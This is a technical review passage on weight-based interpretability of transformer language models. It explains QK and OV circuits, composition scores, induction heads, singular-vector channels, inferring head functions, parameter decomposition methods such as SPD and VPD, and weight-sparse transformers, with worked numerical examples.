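A head in GPT-2 small has four matrices: W_Q, W_K and W_V, which compute its queries, keys and values, and the output matrix W_O. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that these matrices matter only in pairs. Let xᵢ be the residual stream at the current position and xⱼ the residual stream at an earlier one. The attention score is the dot product of a query and a key:

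score = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

The softmax turns the scores, divided by √64 = 8, into attention weights Aᵢⱼ. The head then averages the value vectors and multiplies the result by W_O. Because W_O is linear, it can move inside the sum:

output = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

The head's QK circuit, W_QK, determines where the head attends, and its OV circuit, W_OV, determines what the head copies from there. Both are 768 by 768 matrices, but their rank is at most 64 because each is the product of a 768 by 64 matrix and a 64 by 768 matrix.

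Products of weight matrices, such as W_QK, are more informative than the separate matrices. Doubling every entry of W_Q and halving every entry of W_K changes neither W_QK nor the model's behaviour, so the size of W_Q alone means nothing.

These formulas leave out layer normalisation. Ferrando and colleagues explain that one can fold its learned weights into the next matrix, so only the scale factor remains unknown.

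### Token-to-token tables

Elhage and colleagues interpret the circuits by multiplying them by the embedding matrix W_E and the unembedding matrix W_U. The product W_U W_OV W_E has a row and a column for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Each entry is the amount the head would add to one token's logit if it put all its attention on another. The product W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E gives the attention score for each pair of current and earlier tokens.

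An invented vocabulary of three words shows what a copying head looks like in the first of these tables:

| Attended token | Change in "cat" | Change in "dog" | Change in "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The diagonal is positive, so each token raises its own logit. If the head puts 80% of its attention on "cat" and the rest on "the", it raises the logit of "cat" by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

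A real table has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, so Elhage and colleagues summarise it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scale factor. In the example, the eigenvalues are 4, 2 and 0.5. The eigenvector for 4 contains "cat" and "dog" in equal parts, reflecting that each word raises the other's logit as well as its own. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal, here 6.5. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a head whose eigenvalues are almost all positive is probably copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads, which matched what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the largest entries.

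Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but its first diagonal entry is −1, so the first token lowers its own logit.

Storing a full table would take about 10 gigabytes per head at four bytes per entry. This is unnecessary because the table has rank 64 and is the product of two smaller matrices, W_U W_O, which is 50,257 by 64, and W_V W_E, which is 64 by 50,257. Together they have 6.4 million entries, about 390 times fewer than the table. Multiplying W_U W_O by one column of W_V W_E gives the effects of attending to one token. The table's nonzero eigenvalues are also easy to compute. AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so multiplying the two factors in reverse order gives a 64 by 64 matrix that has all of them.

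Elhage and colleagues studied models with attention layers but no MLPs. In a one-layer model, all the heads' tables and one more table, W_U W_E, describe nearly everything the model does apart from normalisation and token positions. They compare understanding such a model to understanding a giant linear regression, in which no step is mysterious but there is too much to keep in mind.

The tables can also explain a model's errors. Suppose a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and raises the probabilities of "mind" and "bay" so that the model can complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The OV circuit depends only on the attended word, so the head must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of one-layer models.

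### Composition between heads

In a deeper model, a head also reads what earlier heads wrote. If the earlier head's output affects the later head's query, this is query composition, or Q-composition. K-composition works through the key and V-composition through the value. Elhage and colleagues measure each with the Frobenius norm ‖W‖, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If head 1 comes before head 2, the scores are

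Q-composition = ‖W_QK²ᵀ W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖)

K-composition = ‖W_QK² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖)

V-composition = ‖W_OV² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_OV²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖)

where the raised numbers label the heads. The transpose appears in the first formula because the query is on the left of W_QK and the key is on the right.

Suppose a residual stream has two dimensions and an earlier head writes only to direction 1. The head's OV matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so its norm is 1.

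| What the later head reads | Rows of its matrix | Norm of the product | Composition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction 1 | (1, 0), (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Direction 2 | (0, 0), (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Both equally | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1/√2 = 0.71 |

The last score is no higher than chance would produce. If one rotates a matrix at random in d dimensions, the average squared score is 1/d, so a typical score is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.036 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shape.

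We should also expect even the highest scores to be well below 1. Two heads that use the same 64 directions, all with equal strength, score only √64/(8 × 8) = 0.125. A score near 1 requires both heads to concentrate almost all their strength on one shared direction.

The order of the matrices matters too, as an error by Elhage and colleagues shows. To save computation, their software rearranged the factors in these products, which is valid for computing eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm. For example, let A have rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and let B have rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Then AB is zero, while BA has a norm of 1. The original diagram for their two-layer model showed significant composition with only one first-layer head. The corrected version kept that connection but added others, including connections between another first-layer head and two of the later heads.

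### Induction heads

The later heads in that model were induction heads, the standard example of composition because they need two layers. In the sequence "A B … A", a previous token head in the first layer writes information about A into the residual stream at B. The induction head uses this information to form its key at B (K-composition), so the key matches its query at the last A. The head's OV circuit then copies B to the output.

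If this account is right, the OV circuit should be a copying matrix, and the product W_Eᵀ W_QK² W_OV¹ W_E, which compares the current token with the token before the attended one, should be a matching matrix, with high scores for identical tokens. Elhage and colleagues plotted how positive the eigenvalues of the two matrices were for each head, and all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both were positive. The test isn't circular, even though they chose these heads partly for their large K-composition, because a large norm doesn't make eigenvalues positive and the OV circuits played no part in the choice.

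*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) tests the match more directly. It passes each token through the previous token head's OV circuit and the induction head's QK circuit, then checks whether the same token gets the highest attention score. The paper also measures the cosine similarity between the best-matching pair of directions that the two circuits use. This measure needs its own baseline, because two random sets of 64 directions in 768 dimensions have a best match of about 0.55.

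Researchers can compare these predictions with a head's behaviour. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a model 1,000 tokens followed by the same 1,000 tokens again. With N = 1,000 and a(i, j) as the attention from position i to position j, the induction score is

I = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed over i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

This measures the attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first copy. A perfect induction head scores 1, while a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.0007.

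*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) tracked a similar behavioural score during training, together with the sum of the eigenvalues of the matching matrix. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked K-composition scores during training. In later stages, the scores dropped between the future induction heads and first-layer heads other than the previous token heads.

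A head with a high induction score may also do other things. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry information about the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. The two sets hardly overlapped, but in most models the strongest function vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90% to 95% of all heads, and the strongest induction heads ranked similarly high on function vector scores.

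### Strong directions and shared directions

Composition scores work well in small models but become noisy in larger ones. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) computed them for the heads of GPT-2 small that handle the sentences about Mary and John. Pairs of heads that Wang and colleagues had found to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

One reason is that the score gives more weight to directions that a head uses strongly. Suppose an earlier head writes to direction 1 with a strength of 10 and to direction 2 with a strength of 1. Compare two later heads:

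| What the later head reads | Shared directions | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Direction 1 with strength 10, direction 3 with strength 1 | 1 | 100/101 = 0.99 |
| Direction 1 with strength 1, direction 2 with strength 10 | 2 | 14.1/101 = 0.14 |

The second reader shares both directions with the writer but scores much lower. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) propose a measure that ignores strength. The projection kernel adds up the squared cosines of the angles between the space one head writes to and the space another reads from. It would give the two readers in the table scores of 1 and 2. In GPT-2 small, it ranges from 0 to 64. For random spaces, their formula gives an average of 64²/768 = 5.3 with a standard deviation of 0.11. They advise against using this baseline for strict significance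 tests, because even the measured scores closest to it had a noticeably different spread.

They scored all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small and checked whether the top pairs consisted of heads with a known role in the task. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be about 0.25 for a random one, because 36 of the 144 heads have a known role.

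| Method | Queries | Keys | Values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

On this test, the composition score did little better than chance. The projection kernel was better for queries and keys, but Procrustes similarity, an older measure of how well one matrix can be rotated onto another, was better for values. The projection kernel also had the highest average in two other models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. The test favours measures that recover one known circuit, and Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the other measures may detect relationships outside that circuit.

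Their diagrams also led to a new finding about head 4.7, whose weights overlapped unusually strongly with those of many earlier and later heads. They guessed from this that the head mainly passes on information at its own position. They needed the model's activations to test the guess, and the head's attention patterns confirmed that it attends mostly to the current token.

### Singular vectors and narrow channels

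Merullo and colleagues took the opposite approach and looked for individual directions that carry a signal. They used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads the residual stream along v, scales the result by the singular value s, and writes it along u. The vectors v are perpendicular to one another, as are the vectors u. An OV matrix in GPT-2 small has 64 such parts. Learned decompositions such as that of Bushnaq and colleagues can have more parts than the matrix has dimensions.

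In 2022, Millidge and Black examined whether these singular vectors are interpretable. Researchers usually interpret a vector by projecting it to the vocabulary. Multiplying u by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token, and the highest scores show which tokens that part of the head promotes. The dot products of v with the token embeddings show which tokens activate that part of the head.

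Merullo and colleagues used the decomposition to find channels between heads. They computed the composition score with one part of an OV matrix at a time instead of the whole matrix. For S-inhibition head 8.6 and name mover 9.9, one of the 64 parts scored five standard deviations above the average. The other S-inhibition heads showed the same pattern. Duplicate token head 3.0 communicated with the S-inhibition heads mainly through two parts. They found no such narrow channel between previous token heads and induction heads, so the result may not hold for every kind of composition.

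The ordinary score can miss a connection between two heads when the channel between them is narrow. If the heads communicate along one direction and the other 63 are unrelated, the unrelated directions can drown out the signal. Scoring a single part avoids this problem because the part has only one direction.

To test the channels, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value of an S-inhibition head's weight matrix to zero and measured how much more name mover 9.9 attended to the right name than to the repeated one. Removing the component with the highest composition score usually reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, although removing it from head 7.3 had little effect. These effects are large for one component of one head, since three other S-inhibition heads remained intact.

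Next, they replaced an S-inhibition head's output with a multiple of its channel's direction. A large multiple of one sign made the name mover attend less to the first name, and a large multiple of the opposite sign made it attend less to the second, regardless of which name was correct. The channel therefore encodes a name's position, as Wang and colleagues had inferred from patching.

The same channels limited the model on a new task. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, repeated the list with one left out, and asked for the missing object. Changing the values on three channels steered the name mover to any object in a short list, but with about ten objects, the regions of channel values for different positions became small and fragmented. Setting the channels to suit the correct answer's position raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three objects. This isn't a practical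 way to improve the model, since it requires knowing where the answer is, but it shows that the model wasn't using the channels as well as it could.

Merullo and colleagues relied heavily on existing knowledge of GPT-2 small to decide which heads to examine. The method is also harder to apply to many newer models because they encode positions by rotating queries and keys, which makes the QK matrix different for each distance between tokens.

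### Inferring what a head does

Token-to-token tables can also help researchers search for a particular function in every head. Dar and colleagues interpreted heads by the largest entries in such tables. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, point out that tokens with long embedding vectors can dominate these entries, and that many of the entries may come from only a few tokens. They instead begin with a list of word pairs that share a relation, such as "France" and "Paris". For each head, they compute

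score = (pairs whose second word is among the k most promoted by the first) / (all pairs)

For GPT-2, k is 10 for this relation and most others. If the capital is among the ten tokens a head promotes most for 40 of 100 countries, the head's score is 0.40. Ten tokens chosen at random would include the capital for about one country in 5,000. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if its score is at least 0.15, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads. Reversing the signs in the table finds heads that suppress the second word.

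They tested 20 relations in six models with up to 70 billion parameters. First, they compared the score computed from each head's weights with the words the head promoted when the model ran on short prompts. The table shows the correlations across the heads of Llama-3.1 8B. For the first column, they forced each head to attend only to the word itself.

| Relation | Attention to the word only | Normal attention |
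|---|---|---|
| Copying names | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| English to French | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Work to location | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Most correlations were high, but the drop in the last row shows that context can change what a head does. The drops were sometimes larger in Pythia and GPT-2 XL.

Elhelo and Geva also zero-ablated these heads to test whether the model depends on them, which a correlation can't show. In one model, this lowered accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%, while removing random heads lowered it only to 95%. Accuracy on other tasks barely changed, from 89% to 90%. The effect was less specific for comparative adjectives, such as "faster" for "fast". Removing those heads lowered accuracy from 91% to 20%, but it also lowered accuracy on other tasks from 92% to 63%. Either some of these heads also contribute to other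 tasks, or removing them disrupted the model more broadly.

Checking heads against a list of relations can only find functions that a researcher has thought of, so Elhelo and Geva also find the tokens whose embeddings a head's OV matrix amplifies most, look up what the head maps them to, and ask GPT-4o to describe the pattern. This gave descriptions for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One head mapped "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". Fewer heads in early layers had a recognisable pattern.

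### MLPs and bilinear layers

MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but weight-based methods have made less progress on them. Elhage and colleagues explain that researchers cannot multiply together the weight matrices on either side of a neuron because of the nonlinear function between them. Researchers can still analyse each side separately. A neuron's input weights show which directions activate it, and multiplying its output weights by the unembedding matrix shows which logits it changes directly. Apart from the final normalisation, a neuron in the last layer affects the logits only in this direct way. Earlier neurons also affect later MLPs, each of which adds another nonlinear step.

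Bilinear MLPs avoid the problem by replacing the nonlinear function with a product. Each neuron has two weight vectors, w and v, and computes

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀBx, where B = (wvᵀ + vwᵀ)/2

To find the layer's effect along any output direction, one adds up the neurons' matrices B, weighted by how strongly each neuron writes in that direction. The sum is again a single symmetric matrix, and its eigenvectors e and eigenvalues λ give the exact output:

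output = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

For example, if w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), the neuron computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂². The eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so for every input, the output is positive exactly when x₁ is larger in absolute value than x₂. A researcher can't derive such a rule for a whole layer of GPT-2's neurons by multiplying their weights.

The analysis is exact only for the bilinear layer, because attention and normalisation introduce nonlinear steps between layers. Most current language models also use gated MLPs, which apply a nonlinear function to one of two signals before multiplying them, so researchers would need to train a bilinear model to get exact results.

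### From possible connections to used ones

The weights determine what the model would do with any input, but they do not show which inputs occur, so a token-to-token table includes pairs that never appear together in real text. The table is also computed from bare token embeddings, whereas a head in a middle layer receives a residual stream that many other components have changed.

An attention score read from the weights doesn't determine an attention weight either. A position with a score of 5 gets 94% of the attention if nine other positions have scores of 0. If one of those nine has a score of 10 instead, the position with a score of 5 gets less than 1%. The scale factor of layer normalisation also changes from prompt to prompt, so the same weights can have a stronger or weaker effect.

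A high composition score means only that one head could affect another. In the two-dimensional example, the score would still be 1 if no text ever caused the earlier head to write anything. A low score doesn't rule out a connection. Yamagiwa and colleagues found little overlap between the outputs of duplicate token heads and the keys of an S-inhibition head, although Wang and colleagues had reported a link between these heads.

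Path patching can show whether the model uses a connection. To test an induction head, a researcher can run the model on "A B … A" and on the corrupted prompt "C B … A". In the clean run, they replace only the previous token head's contribution to the key at B with its contribution from the corrupted run, which contains C instead of A. If the induction head stops attending to B and the logit of B drops, the model uses the connection on this prompt. If nothing changes, the model may not use the connection here, or another component may compensate for the change.

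Merullo and colleagues used patching to test the channels they had found between the S-inhibition heads and the name mover, replacing only the values along those directions with values from a closely matched sentence. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference and made the model choose the other name 35% of the time. They cite corresponding figures of 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction that Makelov and colleagues had found using gradients. The channels found from the weights had nearly as much effect, although Merullo and colleagues had not optimised them to change the answer. The weights also show which heads write to these directions and which head reads them, so a dormant pathway is a less likely explanation.

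## Splitting weights into parts and training sparse weights

A head's matrices are easiest to interpret if the head does a single job, but many heads don't. Bushnaq and colleagues studied a model in which several heads in one layer jointly attend to the previous token, and the head that contributes most to this also does other things. Many neurons also do several jobs. Researchers have therefore looked for better units in the weights themselves. Parameter decomposition splits a trained model's weights into simple parts. The alternative is to train a new model in which most weights are zero, so that the rest are easier to interpret.

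### Ablation as the training signal

Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of C parts:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each part is a rank-one matrix uvᵀ that reads its input along v and writes its output along u. Singular value decomposition also splits a matrix into rank-one parts, but it doesn't account for how later layers use the output, and it can't give more parts than the matrix has dimensions. Parameter decomposition, which has neither limit, looks for parts that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input.

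Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, find such parts by repeating these steps:

1. Run the original model on an input and record its output.
2. For each part, let a small neural network estimate an importance g between 0 (removable) and 1 (needed).
3. Draw a random number r between 0 and 1 for each part, and multiply the part by m = g + (1 − g)r.
4. Run the model with these weakened parts in place of its weights.
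5. Adjust the parts and the importance estimates by gradient descent. The loss penalises the difference between the two outputs, the total importance, and any gap between the sum of the full parts and the original weights.

A part with an importance of 1 always stays on. A part with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, and the output should stay the same regardless. The loss penalises importance because otherwise the network could mark every part as needed. This penalty pushes the estimates down until the ablations begin to change the output. The ablations here determine what the components are, whereas researchers use ordinary ablations to test components that the architecture has already defined.

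An invented example shows why the strengths have to vary. Suppose a layer passes on a two-dimensional vector unchanged, and the training inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Two parts, one for each dimension, are enough. The third input needs both, so the average is 1.33 parts per input. A decomposition could lower the average to 1 by using a separate part for each input, which reads and writes along that input's direction. A fourth part, the negative of the third, would make the parts sum to the original weights, and no input would need it. But the first two parts also respond to the third input, as the table shows with the fourth part off.

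| Strength of the first two parts | Output for (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 0.5 | (0.9, 1.2) |
| 1 | (1.2, 1.6) |

This lookup table would pass if training only ever removed all the unneeded parts together, but it fails when each one is removed by a random amount. Under the same rule, two parts that cancel each other both count as needed, because removing just one changes the output, even though removing both does not.

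### From gradients to an adversary

The stochastic method replaced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which was introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025). The older method scored each component with gradients, kept the k highest-scoring ones, and trained those to reproduce the model's output. It also penalised components for spanning more ranks or layers than necessary. Every component was a full set of weights, so a hundred components took as much memory as a hundred copies of the model. A rank-one part of a 768 by 768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers to store, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix.

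The researcher also had to choose k in advance, and the gradient scores had the same weaknesses as attribution patching. In June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues removed both problems by learning the importance estimates. Their method recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models used to test the older method, and in two harder ones where that method had failed in practice.

Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted the stochastic method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. In a transformer, a part's importance can depend on other tokens, so they let the network that estimates importance attend to those tokens. In a two-layer toy model trained to do induction, they recovered the expected two steps. Each query and key matrix used a single part, while the second layer's value matrix used 11, perhaps because it has to distinguish 128 tokens. They then decomposed GPT-2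 small on just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Suppressing one or two directions in the first MLP made the right sport much less likely, yet the model still named Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. They suggest that the facts may be stored in that layer, but removing an early step can prevent recall even if the fact is stored later.

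In adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which the interpretability company Goodfire published in April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues use gradient ascent to search for the most damaging ablation strengths and train the parts to withstand these as well as random ones. Random ablations alone can miss large errors because the effects of different parts partly cancel. For example, if 100 unneeded parts each change a logit, half of them by 0.1 and half by −0.1, their combined effect at random strengths is typically about 0.3, but keeping only the positive ones changes the logit by 5.

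They also added a penalty on how often each part is needed, because one rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated mechanisms. If n tokens in a batch need a part, and importance is always 0 or 1, the penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). A part that serves two mechanisms on 100 different tokens each has a penalty proportional to 200 × log₂ 201 ≈ 1,530. For two separate parts, the total is 2 × 100 × log₂ 101 ≈ 1,332, so splitting the part lowers this penalty by 13%, whereas the plain importance penalty would be 200 either way.

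### A test on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, leaving out the embedding and unembedding matrices. They split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 were in use after training. The model needed an average of 205 of them per token. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts switched on. The last column shows what fraction of its original training the model needed to predict text equally well.

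| Parts switched on | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed parts, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The needed parts alone therefore perform about as well as the original model did an eighth of the way through its training. The result is weaker still when an adversary searches for damaging ablations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Removing certain combinations of the parts that the decomposition marks as unneeded can thus severely damage the output.

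In the first comparison with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs, and VPD lost less accuracy for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. But they had trained VPD to reproduce the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer's output. When both methods had the same training objective, VPD no longer had a consistent lead. It still held up better than the transcoders when trained on one objective and tested on another.

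VPD's clearest advantage is that extra capacity does not produce ever narrower parts. With between half and four times as many parts available, VPD still used between 6,500 and 7,000, on the count used for this test, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the number available. VPD's parts were also about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder features. An AI judge, given several texts that activate a part or feature and one that doesn't, picked out the odd one about as reliably for both. This result required ignoring importance values below 0.1.

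### Attention behaviours that span heads

If a head's query and key matrices are both sums of parts, its attention score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σ (v_q·xᵢ)(u_q·u_k)(v_k·xⱼ)

where q runs over the query parts, k over the key parts, and xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual streams at the attending and attended positions. In this model, a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions comes between u_q and u_k. The vectors v are the same for all heads in the layer, while each head has its own section of u, so one pair of parts can act in several heads at once.

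In the second layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found a query part and a key part that the model needs on nearly every token (96.7% and 99.8%). Together they raise attention to nearby tokens in several heads. One of these heads would count as the layer's previous token head, but only about 60% of its attention goes to the previous token. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing other query parts had no clear effect. Ablating that one head would have removed only some of the behaviour, along with anything else the head does.

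The same query part also works with a key part that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the last such boundary, at a different range in each head. A third behaviour occurs almost entirely in two of the six heads, where one query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and directs attention back to "it" or "there". This detector is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

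It is unclear why a model would spread one behaviour over several heads. The heads that attend to recent tokens seem to read mostly different information from them, which would let the layer carry more information than a single head can. Bushnaq and colleagues call this evidence weak.

### Two circuits and an edit by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues trace a whole prediction by building attribution graphs with parts as the nodes. Each edge is the gradient of the target's activation with respect to the source's, multiplied by the source's activation and importance. They block the gradient through all other parts so each edge measures only direct influence.

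After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that predicts "her" with everything else off, and found six. Four use the last attention layer to carry information from "princess" to "lost" that a princess is female. The other two respond to the verb and raise the probability of a pronoun. With only these six parts, "her" gets a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model, so they do very well on the usual test of faithfulness. But when an adversary chose which of the other parts to remove, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six parts promote "her" but don't suppress competing predictions.

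When the parts had to withstand the adversary, the search kept 150 of them, and "her" had a probability of 0.443 in the worst case found. The corresponding graph for "The prince lost" had 160 parts, 95 of them shared with the first. The smallest set for "his" again had six parts, and running them on the sentence about the princess also gave "his". The model may therefore predict a male pronoun unless something indicates otherwise.

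The second case shows how the usual test can miss a whole layer. Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. Removing the second attention layer's output parts at "v" from the full model lowered this to 0.015. When everything outside the graph was switched off, removing the same parts left the probability at about 1.

The adversary's standard may be too strict, however. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy case in which an adversary can add up random noise from unused parts of a network until the output changes. Some of the 150 parts may matter only against such an attack, and the researchers have not settled how robust an explanation needs to be.

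They also used a part to edit the model. It is in the third layer's MLP and responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced what it writes with a vector that promotes "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. If u is the old output vector and u′ the new one, the edited matrix is

W′ = W + (u′ − u)vᵀ

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank additions to a weight matrix. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding tokens less than the edit did, but disturbed other text more. One trained on 947 examples did better on both. They chose emoticons because a few parts seemed to handle only those, so the result shows that such an edit is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would work.

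### Decomposing only what one task needs

A full decomposition takes a lot of compute, but running it on only a few sentences leaves the parts poorly determined. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, explain that the activations on a narrow set of inputs cover only some directions, and a part can do anything in the others. Their July 2026 method trains on the target inputs and ordinary text together. One large catch-all part in each matrix handles whatever the target inputs don't need. It stays on for ordinary text, but an adversary ablates it on the target inputs, so the small parts have to handle those inputs without it.

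They decomposed a 12-layer model, with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, on two lines of Python. The model completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Of the 248 parts they found, some mattered for only one of the two lines, and removing those parts erased that line's completion but barely changed the model's predictions on other text. When they left the ordinary text out of the decomposition, removing the parts they found had large side effects, so the results from the two sentences on basketball and golf should be treated with caution.

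Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped the output vectors within two pairs of parts, and the model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". This is stronger evidence than the ablations, because the training did not require parts that could be rewired. However, they tried only these two pairs, and the target was easy because two memorised phrases are much simpler to isolate than most knowledge.

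A broader test targeted CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, in the four-layer model. It used about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 parts. A model with only these parts stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but broke down on other languages. The method may still miss redundant mechanisms, because the parts it finds can reproduce the output without including every backup.

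### Training a model with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*) aimed for a model that needs no decomposition. They trained models at OpenAI with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, and then pruned away everything a simple task didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Removing the circuit from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

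Gao and colleagues report that sparser weights make a model easier to interpret but less capable. In their announcement, they call such models extremely expensive to train and run, and doubt that anyone will use the method directly to train frontier models. They have also trained sparse models together with an existing dense one, using linear maps that convert activations between the two. Studying the sparse model could then help explain the dense one, to the extent that the two compute in the same way.

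*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits do not match the model's real computations. This fits the finding about "her", where the smallest sufficient set left out most of what the full model was doing.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, find the tokens where the predictions change most, and have a language model write a short Python function that picks out such tokens. One weight, for example, matters at the words "import" and "from". To test a function f, they restore the weight only where f is true and compute

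recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored where f is true − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

They compute the same quantity with the weight restored only where f is false. If the two values are 0.88 and 0.10, the score is 0.88, the smaller of 0.88 and 1 − 0.10. A function passes if it scores at least 0.75 and is true of at most half of all tokens.

According to their abstract, 12% to 31% of the weights in sparse models have such a description, but the figures in the detailed results differ. The table shows the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed the test on one new piece of text, and the share that passed reliably across ten.

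| Model | One new text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text, and the sparse one did about six times better on the stricter test. The absolute figures are less certain, since using a different language model to write the functions changed some rates by up to 30 percentage points. The functions can also test only nearby tokens. One weight helps the model avoid closing a quotation too early, and its best description scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token but 0.83 when it could go back eight tokens.

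Single weights can reveal structure that a neuron's activation does not. One neuron in the sparse code model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. But describing when a weight matters does not explain what the model does with it.

### Whether to explain activations or parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that methods based on activations explain the wrong object. A transcoder is usually much wider than the MLP it replaces, so it can compute things the MLP could not and may reproduce the MLP's output in a different way. By contrast, any combination of VPD's parts is a possible setting of the original model's weights, which also makes it easier to turn an explanation into an edit.

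They also want explanations of single inputs to add up to an explanation of the whole model. If one set of parts explains one input and a second set explains another, turning on both sets should still give the right output for each input. The lookup table in the invented example fails this test, because turning on the parts for both (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) changes the outputs to (1.36, 0.48) and (1.2, 0.8). VPD trains for this property, but it is unclear how fully it succeeds, because it is weak against longer attacks.

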